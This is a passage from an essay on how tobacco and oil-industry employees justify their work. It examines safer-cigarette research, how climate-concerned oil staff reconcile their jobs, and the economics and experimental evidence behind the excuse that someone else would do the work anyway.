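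In the late 1980s, R.J. Reynolds test-marketed Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it and cost an estimated $300 million or more to develop. Most people who tried it gave up after one cigarette, and campaigners asked the FDA to regulate it as a drug-delivery device. Dan Webb, a lawyer for Philip Morris, said the public health community had "absolutely destroyed that product". Philip Morris withdrew its own experimental brand, Next, which had almost no nicotine, after similar complaints. But Next had hardly sold, and it may have been more dangerous than ordinary cigarettes because people smoked harder to get the little nicotine it contained.

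Wakeham came to share some of this resentment. He told Kluger he had been "a little bit naive" to think the industry's critics wanted a better cigarette, when in his view they wanted cigarettes to disappear. The critics had reason to be suspicious, because they had already seen low-tar brands sold as a healthier choice. But their opposition also affected inventors who had no part in that. In 1987 the FDA banned Favor, a smokeless nicotine inhaler developed by a doctor and one of his patients.

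The argument about lawsuits is partly right as well. A company that admitted the danger in 1963 would have risked ruin while its rivals went on denying it. In 1997 the industry and the states suing it proposed a settlement that would have given the companies considerable legal protection and required them to share their safety research. Anti-smoking activists opposed the protection, and Congress removed it from the resulting bill. The companies then spent more than $40 million on advertising to defeat the bill. Their final settlement with the states, in 1998, gave them no immunity.

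Yet the companies' legal exposure grew with every year of denial. Farone thought they would have avoided this problem if they had told the truth from the start. He testified in the racketeering case that they avoided safer cigarettes because they did not want to admit that smoking was harmful, according to California Healthline's *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case That He Researched Safer Cigarettes*. *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* (Los Angeles Times) reports that Judge Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had suppressed research, destroyed documents and lied to the public for more than 50 years. But she also found that the government had failed to prove that they deliberately chose not to market less hazardous cigarettes.

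### Nicotine without smoke

The most successful alternative to cigarettes came from outside the industry. Hon Lik, a Chinese pharmacist and heavy smoker whose father had lung cancer, patented an electronic cigarette in 2003. It turns a liquid containing nicotine into vapour. Shapiro estimates that 114 million people used such devices in 2023. Tobacco companies now sell them too, along with heated tobacco and nicotine pouches, which people hold in the mouth.

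There is good reason to expect these products to be less harmful than cigarettes, because carbon monoxide and several groups of carcinogens form when tobacco burns. But nitrosamines can form without burning, so heated tobacco may not avoid them entirely. Shapiro writes that independent evidence from around the world shows that people can take nicotine with substantially less risk. He credits rapid falls in smoking to heated tobacco in Japan and to snus, a moist oral tobacco, in Norway and Sweden.

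Shapiro wrote his paper with a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, formerly the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International had financed. The paper states that the funder had no part in it, and Shapiro is scathing about the industry's past. The funding doesn't make his claims wrong, but it is a reason to check them against other research.

Opponents of the industry doubt both the products and the science behind them. Expose Tobacco's *Will Big Tobacco's History of Failed "Safer" Products Repeat Itself?* compares today's users to test subjects, because nobody yet knows the products' long-term effects, and accuses the companies of marketing to young people. Truth Initiative's *How the tobacco industry is renewing its assault on science* warns that industry-funded research is repeating old tactics. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*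 examines how British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International take part in scientific events. The companies have lied before, so these critics have good reason to distrust them, but that history can't establish how toxic a vapour is.

A product that is safer for each user can still increase total harm. The Institute of Medicine counted a product as harm-reducing only if it lowered total death and disease from tobacco. If vaping carried a tenth of the risk of smoking, nine new users who would never have smoked would cancel out the benefit from one smoker who switched. Laboratory tests alone can't determine whether a product reduces total harm, because that also depends on who takes it up and whether they would otherwise have quit.

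### When insiders' work reached the product

The scientists failed despite having enough money and staff. Within five years of taking charge, Wakeham had a department of 500. But research managers could start expensive projects without the support they would need to finish them. At Liggett, another American company, James Mold spent more than a decade on a secret project to neutralize carcinogens with additives, and eliminated some tumours in tests on mice. When he presented it in 1978, the board was astonished at how much he had spent. The lawyers were alarmed because Liggett was attacking the same mouse test in court, so it could hardly use the test to advertise a safer cigarette.

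A change was more likely to succeed if the company could sell it without admitting that cigarettes were dangerous. The company could describe a low-tar cigarette as "mild" or "light", and it didn't have to explain a cheaper way to punch holes in paper. Mold's cigarette would have implied that all the others were dangerous, and rival companies pressed Liggett not to sell it. Smokers who tried it also said that it tasted awful, so the companies never learned what would have happened to one that tasted good.

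Outside pressure could affect whether companies pursued safer products. At British American Tobacco in the 1960s, the physicist Charles Ellis led work on Ariel, a device that heated tobacco to release nicotine. The company abandoned it in 1969, and Shapiro suggests that it lost interest partly because the strict laws it had expected never came. Premier flopped, but it prompted Philip Morris to experiment with other ways to heat tobacco. Philip Morris was also worried that drug companies might start selling nicotine for pleasure. Its experiments led to a device called Accord in 1997, which failed, and much later to IQOS, which sold. By 2024, smoke-free products brought in 40 percent of Philip Morris International's revenue, and cigarettes and other burned tobacco brought in the rest.

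Farone wanted a regulator to set safety standards that every company would have to meet. No firm would then have had to confess before its rivals did, and managers could not have shelved a safer design just because it was inconvenient. FDA officials told Schwartz that they might eventually require such improvements. Philip Morris opposed giving the FDA that authority, and Webb argued that the agency might restrict cigarettes to people with a prescription. The Supreme Court ruled against the FDA in 2000, and Congress did not give the agency power over tobacco until 2009, 25 years after Farone was fired.

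## How do oil and gas employees reconcile their jobs with climate change?

Oil workers can claim a much larger benefit for their product than cigarette makers could, because most people depend on oil and gas to heat their homes, travel or get food to the shops, while nobody needs to smoke. But the harm also reaches far more people, because burning these fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the climate for everyone, including people who have used very little of them. Halttunen, Slade and Staffell (2022) point out in *We don't want to be the bad guys* that the oil industry can't go on operating as it does now if the world is to meet the goal for limiting warming that governments agreed in Paris in 2015.

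### Do they accept that oil does harm?

An oil worker who doubts that people are changing the climate has little to reconcile. Lefsrud and Meyer (2012), in *Science or Science Fiction?*, studied survey responses from 1,077 professional engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. They found five groups, which together made up 92 percent of the sample:

| Group | Share | Typical view |
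|---|---|---|
| Comply with Kyoto | 36% | People are the main cause of climate change, and governments should act through treaties such as the 1997 Kyoto Protocol |
| Nature is overwhelming | 24% | Changes in the climate are part of natural cycles |
| Fatalists | 17% | The causes are both human and natural, but the risk is small |
| Economic responsibility | 10% | The real cause is uncertain, and regulation would damage the economy |
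| Regulation activists | 5% | The causes are both human and natural, and regulation is worthwhile |

Only the largest group clearly accepted the scientific consensus that people are the main cause of climate change. Some respondents worked for government regulators or in related industries, so the percentages don't describe oil employees alone. All respondents had technical training, so ignorance of science is unlikely to explain their doubts.

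Schaefer and Bouwmeester's definition of moral disengagement would not cover people who sincerely think the warming is natural, because they see no wrongdoing to excuse. But self-interest may have helped them reach that belief. Halttunen and colleagues quote the psychologist Gifford, who wrote that people with a financial stake in fossil fuels often find it easier to change their minds about the harm than to leave their jobs. Whatever the motive, this justification fails because the evidence that human emissions are the main cause of recent warming is overwhelming.

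### What climate specialists say

Outright denial is rare among the people oil companies employ to work on climate change. Halttunen and colleagues interviewed 12 people who did such work at large international oil companies or had done it in the past. Eight still worked in the industry, two had retired, and two had left for careers in climate change mitigation. The interviews were anonymous and typically lasted about 35 minutes. All 12 agreed in some form that climate change was a significant threat and that the industry's operations conflicted with stopping it. They responded to the conflict in six ways:

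- Acceptance: other goals matter more, especially bringing energy to poor countries.
- Confrontation: the industry has to change.
- Transcendence: oil companies can prosper in clean energy, so the conflict will disappear.
- Transfer of responsibility: governments, customers or investors have to act.
- Projection: other companies, other industries or the critics themselves have a worse problem.
- Questioning realism: the change will be slower and harder than people think.

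The researchers regarded acceptance, confrontation and transcendence as ways of managing the conflict, and the other three as defences against it. Each person used several of the six. People who had left the industry demanded change most often, while employees of companies based outside Europe demanded it least often and were the most defensive. But each group contained only three to five people, and two people from the same company could disagree sharply.

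The people who had left were the most likely to question whether climate plans were realistic. If these doubts were purely an excuse for staying, the people who left should have needed them least. They may have doubted the plans because they knew a lot about energy systems. Most of the interviewees who expected a slow transition also thought the world could cut its emissions drastically by 2050.

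All 12 employees praised their critics for speaking up, though some found the public hypocritical. One admired how Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, had mobilized children and their parents. This doesn't fit Ashforth and Kreiner's prediction that morally tainted workers would attack their critics more. Climate specialists may partly agree with the critics, or the 12 may have wanted to be polite to university researchers who study climate policy.

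### Five justifications and the facts behind them

Most of oil employees' defences of their work fall into five groups. Each uses a mechanism or tactic from the two research traditions and also depends on a factual claim.

| Justification | Kind of reasoning | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| People need energy | Moral justification | The oil meets needs that cleaner energy can't yet meet |
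| We are cleaner than our rivals | Advantageous comparison | The company's oil does less damage and takes the place of dirtier oil |
| Customers demand it | Displacement of responsibility | The company responds to demand without doing much to shape it |
| I can change the company from within | Identity work, and sometimes moral justification | Staff can affect what the company produces and invests in |
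| The harm is natural or exaggerated | Disregard of consequences | Human emissions are not the main cause, or will do little damage |

The strongest of these arguments is that people need energy. An engineer who had worked in very poor countries said that they could escape poverty only if someone provided them with energy, and few people would deny that they need more. But several of Halttunen's interviewees said that many of these countries will also suffer the most from climate change. The argument also equates energy with fossil energy. It justifies supplying fuel to a clinic that has no other source of power, but an oil company sells to whoever pays, including people who could easily use less.

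Some interviewees argued that Western companies produce oil more responsibly than state-owned companies in Russia or the Middle East because they have to answer to their investors. Researchers can check this by measuring emissions per barrel. However, most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning the fuel, so who pumped it makes little difference to the climate. One interviewee said that oil companies "can't decarbonise" because carbon is inherent to their business. The comparison is also irrelevant if both kinds of company keep producing, so it matters how much of the lost oil other companies would supply if one cut production.

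The appeal to customers is partly true as well. Drivers do choose to buy petrol, and Halttunen and colleagues say that calling this response defensive does not make it unfounded. Peeters, Diependaele and Sterckx (2019), in *Moral Disengagement and the Motivational Gap in Climate Change*, think people in general do so little about the climate partly because ordinary moral judgment copes badly with such a complex problem, and partly because they are tempted to avoid responsibility. An oil employee who says that drivers ignore their own part in the problem may therefore be right, but this doesn't reduce the employee's part in it.

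The companies also helped create the demand they point to. Large oil companies lobbied against limits on emissions and confused the public debate about the science. Nick Smith, whose family has supplied coal and oil for four generations, says in *As the Oil Majors Retreat on Climate Promises, Industry Insiders Are Asking* (Wallis, 2026) that companies that cite rising demand ignore their own influence on markets and investment.

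### Changing the company from within

Unlike most of their colleagues, climate and sustainability staff can justify their work by pointing out that their job is to reduce the damage the company does. They are the oil industry's closest counterparts to William Farone at Philip Morris.

Wright, Nyberg and Grant (2012), in *Hippies on the third floor*, interviewed 36 sustainability managers and consultants working in or for large Australian companies in various industries. They described themselves mainly as green change agents, rational managers or committed activists, and switched between these depending on the situation. A manager might talk about costs in a budget meeting and about saving the planet with friends. This is mostly identity work, because they are describing what kind of people they are, not claiming that the company's conduct is acceptable. It can become an excuse if someone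 who thinks of herself as a change agent stops checking whether anything has changed.

Demers and Gond (2020), in *The moral microfoundations of institutional complexity*, looked for such checks at a Canadian oil sands company, whose business is controversial for its emissions and its effects on land and water. They interviewed 52 executives, managers and employees at the headquarters, an extraction site and a refinery. The company had argued for years that its profits paid for social benefits and for expensive projects to limit the damage, such as cleaning up ponds of mining waste. Then a new chief executive announced that every unit would pursue profit, social well-being and a healthy environment together.

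Staff responded to the new strategy in four ways. Some, including many at headquarters, treated it as obviously right and avoided testing it, which Demers and Gond call sheltering. One employee in charge of introducing it said that being a sustainable company meant being a responsible one, and that this felt intuitive. Other staff supported the strategy by citing evidence that it was working, while a third group challenged it with evidence of failure. The most critical denied that the company could reconcile these goals at all. One manager found it hard to argue that "an oil sands project is good for the environment".

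The staff on either side who looked for evidence treated the strategy as a claim that could be false. Those who shielded it from scrutiny relied on the company's good character, much as James Bowling had at Philip Morris. This was not necessarily dishonest, since the strategy was new and employees who had seen the company spend heavily on past clean-ups had some reason to trust it.

Some people feel no need to reconcile their work with climate change. *Living with contradictions* (2015), a study of senior managers in the energy and power industry in northern Europe, found that most did not seem to mind the contradictions between their concern for sustainability and the other things they said and did. Researchers who look for ways people reduce their discomfort may therefore overestimate how much they felt.

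### Staff outside the climate departments

Most oil employees have little to do with climate policy. *Enacting aspirational modes of being*, a University of Southampton study, draws on 30 interviews, mostly with people at the five largest Western oil companies. Seventeen interviewees worked in support functions such as human resources, finance and supply chains, and six were engineers. The lead researcher had worked for an oil company and found interviewees partly through his contacts, which may have made them more willing to be frank.

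The companies' annual reports and speeches portrayed employees as fully behind the strategy, but the interviews showed a wider range of views. Some people repeated the company's arguments as their own, and some blamed politicians for the slow pace of change. Helen, a pseudonym for a woman with 26 years in the industry, said she would not have stayed so long if she hadn't felt the company was always trying to do the right thing, "whether or not they are". Others judged the company's claims for themselves but went along with them, while the most cynical dismissed them as publicity. People also moved from one view to another, sometimes during an interview.

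Several employees described feeling guilty despite their justifications. One man wept when he thought about what he would say to his daughter. Another said the industry's 20 percent pay premium was roughly what it cost to get people to sell their souls. Angela felt so guilty about a bonus during a cost-of-living crisis that she gave large sums to her children's teachers, and Jay lived without a car and ate little meat. This fits the idea, which Schaefer and Bouwmeester discuss, that good deeds elsewhere can make up for harm at work. But Jay and Angela acted out of guilt, so they evidently still had qualms about their work.

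Both groups of employees cite the need for energy and the responsibility of governments. But many of the Southampton interviewees saw no way to make a difference at work, so they changed their habits at home, while most of the climate specialists hoped to speed up the move to clean energy from their own jobs. The specialists have a better justification if they succeed, but they also depend more on what the company decides.

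Employees in other departments can also take reassurance from the climate staff's work. Elaine, who worked in a support function, said she would feel differently about a company that was not moving towards other kinds of energy, because she needed to believe she was doing something good for the future. So the company's clean-energy projects helped her feel comfortable in an unrelated job. Even if the projects achieve little, they may help the company keep its staff.

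In *Coping, hoping and acting*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from Southampton, Littel examines how employees justify being part of the industry and argues that their justifications help sustain its market-led approach to the environment. Littel also studied people who work in oil and gas while taking part in climate activism. Their existence suggests that some employees stay without persuading themselves that the work is harmless.

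Workers on rigs and platforms have more pressing worries. British offshore workers have told researchers about chronic job insecurity and its effects on their mental health. *How do oil and gas workers cope with a changing economy* (2025) found that workers worried about the future of their children and families, and expected to leave an industry their communities depend on. Some offshore workers say they are ashamed of their job or hide it. According to Henley Business School's *UK oil and gas workers left behind in the energy transition*, the stigma of having worked in oil and gas is one of the barriers to finding work in renewable energy. Public disapproval can therefore keep people in the industry as well as push them to leave.

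### When the companies cut back their climate plans

Around 2020, several large oil companies promised to cut emissions and invest more in clean energy. BP and Shell later weakened their targets or put more money into oil and gas. These changes gave staff who had hoped to change the companies from within evidence of how much influence they had.

One of the Southampton interviewees, Rachel, joined her company because she admired its renewables strategy. She left after about ten years, when colleagues told her nothing could be done and she should get on with her work. Years later the company announced a new green strategy and offered her a part in it, so she came back. Within two years oil prices rose and the company scaled down its plans. She burst into tears and had to leave the office. She had come to think that the transition would be slow as long as investors had to get what they wanted.

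One employee, Gary, had doubts about joining a "dirty" industry, but the company's clean-energy plans reassured him. A few weeks into the job, he saw that the company was turning back to oil and gas, and he decided to look for work elsewhere. Julie considered the criticism that her chief executive was backtracking and concluded that the company had found the right balance. She may have been right about the business, but she also noticed that she tended to defend the company because the criticism felt personal.

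People who leave because of an employer's effect on the climate are sometimes called climate quitters. Those interviewed for The Conversation's *Why young workers are leaving fossil fuel jobs* had seen a gap between what their employers announced about clean energy and what the companies prioritized internally, and some had tried and failed to bring about change. A few leave publicly. In 2022, the safety consultant Caroline Dennett ended her contract with a major oil company in a LinkedIn video, accusing the company of "double-talk" on climate (Ware, *Climate quitting*).

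In February 2026, a group of former employees launched Life After Oil, a network for people who have left the industry or are thinking about it. Its members disagree about whether others should stay. Wallis, a member of its core team who left Texaco in the 1990s, quotes a former finance director who said that staying required so much denial that it became too painful. Wallis also cites research suggesting that more than a quarter of oil and gas workers are considering leaving, but doesn't say how many are considering it because of climate change. Insecure work could also explain it. The network's stories come from people who decided to leave, and people who think they are still achieving something inside the industry have less reason to join.

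In *Leavers' party* (2026), Jo Alexander, a former senior manager at BP, gives the fullest account of losing faith in change from within. Alexander writes that in 2020, employees who wanted change felt they were persuading chief executives to take a longer view. Even colleagues who cared little about the climate could be proud of their employer. From 2023, high oil prices, a political backlash and pressure from investors pushed the companies back towards short-term profit. Alexander concluded that, at least for now, no amount of effort by insiders could overcome that pressure.

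The insiders may still have helped bring about the promises of 2020, and some of the projects may survive. But it is hard to tell how much they contributed, because governments and investors were also asking for such promises at the time. When investors changed their minds, the employees' support was not enough to protect the plans. Tobacco scientists had similar trouble with safer designs that threatened their companies' profits or legal position.

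Some current and former employees have used their position as shareholders to put pressure on oil companies. Alexander reports that five current and 19 former Shell employees filed a joint resolution for the annual meetings of Shell and BP, questioning whether the companies would remain viable if oil and gas prices fell. Investors may take this financial argument more seriously than a moral one.

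Alexander also says that employees who stay tell themselves that they are small cogs, that the company would replace them if they left, and that the job might as well go to someone who cares about the planet. Alexander accepts that a company will not change because one person leaves, but argues that people should also consider the good they could do elsewhere.

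## Is it true that someone else would do the work anyway?

In October 2016, some British MPs wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia because of alleged war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, answered that the gap would "rapidly be filled by other Western countries" with fewer scruples. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) gives this as an example of the replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will". Employees use it too, including the oil staff Jo Alexander described.

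Whatever its moral force, the excuse depends on how much of the work others would do. Other countries might have supplied all, half or none of the weapons that Britain withheld. Replaceability is the degree to which an outcome would be the same if a given person or firm withdrew. It is complete only if someone else would do all the same work, just as well and just as soon.

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours helped to popularize the idea. A surgeon may perform 100 life-saving operations, but most of those patients would have lived anyway if another surgeon had taken the job. In its early days, the organization sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. It apologized for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). A worker's true effect is usually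 smaller than it looks, but that doesn't tell anyone how much smaller, and someone in a very harmful job could still do a lot of harm even if their true effect were half of what it seems.

### What happens when one worker leaves

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses introductory economics to estimate how many jobs an occupation gains when one more person joins it. The same reasoning applies to how many it loses when someone leaves.

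Suppose that 10,000 engineers design missiles for many competing firms, and one of them, Marta, quits. The firms are now one engineer short, so they offer slightly higher pay. The higher pay attracts some engineers from other industries and leads some firms to employ fewer engineers.

Two numbers determine which response is larger. The elasticity of supply, *s*, is the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of demand, *d*, is the percentage by which the number of engineers that firms want falls when pay rises by 1 percent. If pay rises by *x* percent, the number of willing engineers grows by *s* times *x* percent and the number of posts shrinks by *d* times *x* percent. Pay stops rising when the two changes together close the gap that Marta left. New recruits therefore fill a share *s*/(*s* + *d*) of the gap, and the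 rest is the net fall in work:

**net fall = *d* / (*s* + *d*)**

If *s* is 2 and *d* is 0.5, the net fall is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2. Marta's departure lowers total missile design by a fifth of her work, and other people do the remaining four-fifths. If those people are 10 percent less productive than she was, they do 0.72 of her work, and the total falls by 0.28.

If 1,000 departures would reduce the number of posts in the industry by 200, each departure removes 0.2 posts on average. A single departure raises pay by only 0.004 percent in this example, which may seem too little to make any firm cancel a post. Most single departures may have no effect on the number of posts, but some must reduce it for the total to fall by 200.

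80,000 Hours tentatively applied this model to several kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Effect of one worker on the total | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of training places, such as British barristers | Close to 0 | Other qualified applicants are waiting |
| Banking and consultancy | Probably less than 0.5 | People move easily between these and other industries |
| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Staff particularly want this work, so lower pay drives few of them away |
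| Highly specialized posts | Close to 1 | The employer can't find anyone else suitable |

These are informed guesses, because economists have rarely measured both elasticities for a single industry. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the effect in an ordinary job market at 0.2 to 0.8. The lower figure applies when supply is four times as elastic as demand, and the higher figure when the reverse is true.

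An accountant at a cigarette company is probably near the bottom of this range, since accountants can work almost anywhere. Marta may be too, because a defence ministry that has ordered 500 missiles will still want them if engineers become a little more expensive. But if her replacement used to design medical scanners, her departure also means slightly less work on scanners, and a full account of her effect would include that.

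### Rare talent, founders and first movers

The formula assumes that many workers have similar ability and that pay adjusts until the market clears. Neither assumption holds for someone with a very rare skill. An employer who can't find anyone else to do the job may leave the post empty, and then none of the work gets done.

Founders are an even worse fit, because there is no post to fill until they create it. If a founder decides against starting a company, someone else may later start a similar one, but it might have different aims, investors or products.

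For first movers, the main question is timing. Somebody else would probably have come up with most inventions eventually, so an inventor who holds back usually just delays them. A two-year delay may matter far more for a weapon in wartime than for a kitchen gadget. First movers can also add more to the total than their own work. Someone who shows that a product works and sells will attract competitors and investors, so the effect can be larger than 1, which the formula doesn't allow. Critics of frontier labs say the labs have drawn others into the AI race in this way.

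Claims about what a rival would do are also hard to check. The Manhattan Project's scientists justified their work by the threat of a German bomb. They had good reason to fear one, but Germany had made little progress toward building it.

### What happened when scientists disappeared

Economists have studied cases in which scientists left for reasons unrelated to their work, which is a fairer test than comparing people who chose to leave with people who stayed. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no sign that the colleagues they left behind became less productive. But his *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) found that losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's overall output by about four times as much as losing 10 percent of its buildings to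 Allied bombing. The damage from the dismissals also lasted for decades, longer than the damage from the bombing. Losing star scientists was especially harmful.

So the universities did not find equally good replacements, even though they had enough time to look. However, many of the dismissed scientists continued their careers in Britain or the United States, and some worked on the atomic bomb. German science lost far more than science as a whole did. Similarly, someone who leaves one company for its competitor may hurt the first company without greatly changing what the industry produces.

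Studies of scientists who died measure what happens when someone leaves a field entirely. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields that such scientists left behind. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, but outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

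In those fields, other people did step in, but they did different work. This complicates the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because quitting could set the research back or help it along. A leading weapons designer who quits might end a whole line of research, or might make room for a newcomer with a better idea.

There is evidence about ordinary employees as well as stars. In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger and Heining (2022) studied German firms where an employee had died unexpectedly. For several years after the death, the firm paid the remaining workers more and was more likely to keep them. A firm that could immediately hire an equally good newcomer would have had no reason to do so. For the same project, Nathan Lazarus designed a model to estimate the cost of replacing workers and how well they can substitute for people in other occupations. Ordinary workers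 are therefore harder to replace than the excuse implies, at least for a while, though firms do carry on without them.

### How much oil would others pump?

Companies can be replaceable, just as workers can. Oil trades on a world market, so when one producer withholds it, the price rises and other producers pump more. Economists call this leakage. The Ivey Energy Centre, a Canadian research centre, notes that leakage makes emissions fall by less than the withheld oil would have produced. The formula for engineers applies here too, using the elasticities of oil supply and demand.

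A barrel of oil causes roughly 500 to 600 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions (in carbon dioxide equivalent) from extraction to use, according to a 2018 Stockholm Environment Institute report on California. But limiting Californian production would prevent less than that per barrel, because oil from elsewhere would replace part of it. Two of the institute's researchers, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus, estimated this effect in 2014 for the Keystone XL pipeline from Canada. They calculated that world consumption would rise by 0.6 barrels for every extra barrel the pipeline allowed companies to produce.

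If the same figure holds in reverse, other producers replace 40 percent of each barrel that a company leaves in the ground, and the world burns 0.6 barrels less. At 550 kilograms of emissions a barrel, that prevents about 330 kilograms. This estimate depends on uncertain elasticities, and it would change if the replacement oil were much cleaner or dirtier. But it suggests that other producers would replace less than half of the oil, not all of it, as an executive implies by saying "others would only pump it instead."

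An individual employee has to consider both whether her employer could replace her and whether other companies would make up for her employer's lost output. Suppose that if a gifted geologist left, her company would produce 1,000 fewer barrels because nobody else there would have found them. Other companies would then supply about 400 of those barrels, so her departure would reduce total production by about 600.

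### Who takes the job instead?

Whether someone else will do the work also depends on how many people object to it. Robert Frank (*What Price the Moral High Ground?*, 1996) asked Cornell University students about pairs of similar jobs, such as writing advertisements for Camel cigarettes or for the American Cancer Society. Most wanted considerably more money to work for the less admirable employer. These choices were hypothetical, but laboratory evidence is consistent with them. According to *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024), Schneider, Brun and Weber (2020) found that morally questionable tasks came to pay more and that people sorted themselves between the tasks.

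Extra pay does not prove that an industry's workers have moral doubts. The 20 percent premium one oil employee described could partly reflect skill, danger or remote locations. But if many engineers refuse to design missiles at any likely wage, higher pay attracts fewer replacements, so each departure matters more. In Marta's case, if the elasticity of supply fell from 2 to 0.5, the effect of her leaving would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

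People who mind a kind of harm least are the most willing to take a job that causes it, so Marta's replacement may be as skilled as she is but less troubled by civilian deaths. If she leaves, there could be slightly fewer missiles, but each could be a little more dangerous to bystanders. This is the strongest argument for a conscientious person to stay, and Johnson made the same argument for British arms sales.

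### How people use the excuse in experiments

Falk and colleagues tested this excuse by offering 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice being gassed. Some then decided alone about one mouse each, and 46.0 percent of them took the money. The others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member of a group took the €10, all eight of its mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent of participants took the money. Every group had at least one member who did, so all the groups' mice died.

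The mice were left over from laboratory breeding, and the laboratory would normally have killed them all. Participants learned this only afterwards. So each person who refused while deciding alone saved a mouse, while those who refused in groups saved none.

People who thought it unlikely that all seven other members would refuse were much more likely to take the money. But about 18 percent of those who were certain they couldn't save the mice still refused.

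People might have adopted pessimistic beliefs about the others to excuse themselves. The researchers checked this in a second experiment, in which participants could take €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. They asked 87 uninvolved people to guess how likely seven members of a group were to all donate. These observers' guesses were about the same as the participants', and both were far too high. The participants therefore overestimated their influence, whereas self-deception would have led them to underestimate it.

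In the charity experiment, 39.7 percent of people took the money when they decided alone, and 58.3 percent did so in groups. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the group figure rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the figure for people deciding alone hardly changed. In a third version, group members chose one after another and knew what earlier members had done. One selfish choice was again enough to cancel the whole group's donation, and 28 of 30 groups lost it. Once someone had cancelled the donation, refusing the money could no longer help any children, and about 95 percent of the remaining members took it.

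Ziegler and colleagues tested the excuse in a market. An earlier version of their paper describes how five buyers and five sellers traded with one another, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In one market, each person could trade only once, so someone who held back could reduce the number of trades. In another, any trader could serve the whole market, so holding back achieved nothing. In the first market, 16 percent of people tried to make trades that brought them a tiny profit at a comparatively large cost to the charity. In the second, 83 percent did.

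A few unscrupulous traders could have made most of the trades in the second market, but they could not account for 83 percent of the participants. The researchers also ran a version in which everyone knew that the other traders had ordinary moral views, and the result was just as bad. Participants traded more when the researchers led them to believe that more of the others were trading.

The participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all the markets, but where they were replaceable they did it anyway. Moral disengagement would predict a change in how people judge the act or their own responsibility for it. Their judgment of the act did not change, though they may still have felt less responsible. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) proposes that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace, and traders could apply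 the same rule to themselves.

Other experiments suggest that social norms can limit the use of this excuse. The 2017 version of *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* reported that people used it when no norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but not when one did. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) concludes only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse. Traders in the vaccine market ignored a norm, so having one is evidently not always enough.

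*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested this excuse on 2,369 German adults. Participants chose, for example, between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey with much lower emissions. A fifth of them had one of their choices carried out, as either a cash payment or a donation to a climate charity. Telling people that someone else might take the seat raised the share who chose the flight by 5.5 percentage points. The effect was similar but less certain for a cheap T-shirt, and there was no clear effect for apples from New Zealand.

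Another group read that if they didn't fly, the seat might stay empty, and this raised the share who chose the flight by 12.1 percentage points. The two messages contradicted each other about the seat, yet both led more people to fly. Both groups also read that the plane would leave anyway, which may be why more of them chose the flight. But the results are preliminary, and they also fit the idea that people will take whichever excuse is available.

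These experiments show that people act more selfishly when they think they are replaceable, and that this belief is sometimes correct. They are weaker evidence on whether markets in general corrupt people. Falk and Szech's earlier mouse experiment seemed to show that markets do, but Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir attribute its result to repeated play. The experiments also involve small sums and a few minutes among strangers, whereas an engineer has years to reconsider and much more to lose by refusing.

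### An excuse that makes itself true

The excuse was true for nearly everyone in the mouse groups. Because 58.6 percent of participants took the money, a typical group of eight had four or five members who did, and the mice would still have died if any one of them had refused. But this was true only because others in the group also took the money, and all eight mice would have lived if all eight members had refused.

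A group can get there because each member can save the mice only if all seven others refuse. If each of the others has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. Someone who cares only about consequences should then take the €10 if the lives of the eight mice are worth less than about €21 to him (€10 divided by 0.48).

If each of the others instead refuses with a probability of 54 percent, the rate among people who decided alone, the chance that all seven refuse falls to about 1.3 percent. The same person should then take the money unless the mice are worth almost €750 to him. So people with quite strong objections take it too, which further lowers the chance that everyone else refuses and gives people with even stronger objections a reason to join them. Falk and colleagues call this "moral unraveling". They estimated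 that the deaths of eight mice were as bad for the average participant as losing about €71, yet the group members killed them for €10 each.

Experience can make the problem worse. In the earlier version of their paper, Ziegler and colleagues found that people who had traded in the less restricted markets became too pessimistic about the other traders' morals. They had seen others trade and gave too little weight to the possibility that those people, too, were trading only because they felt replaceable. An engineer who sees none of her colleagues resign could make the same mistake, and Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore perhaps did.

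Refusing does more good in a labour market than in the mouse experiment, where one person's choice could kill all the mice. An industry with half as many engineers would probably produce less, so each refusal does some good on average. But the formula treats the other engineers as replacements who respond only to pay. If they are also waiting to see what everyone else does, a public resignation may persuade some of them to refuse, which would reduce the work by more than the formula predicts. A resignation whose reasons stay secret, like Rotblat's from Los Alamos, can't have this effect.

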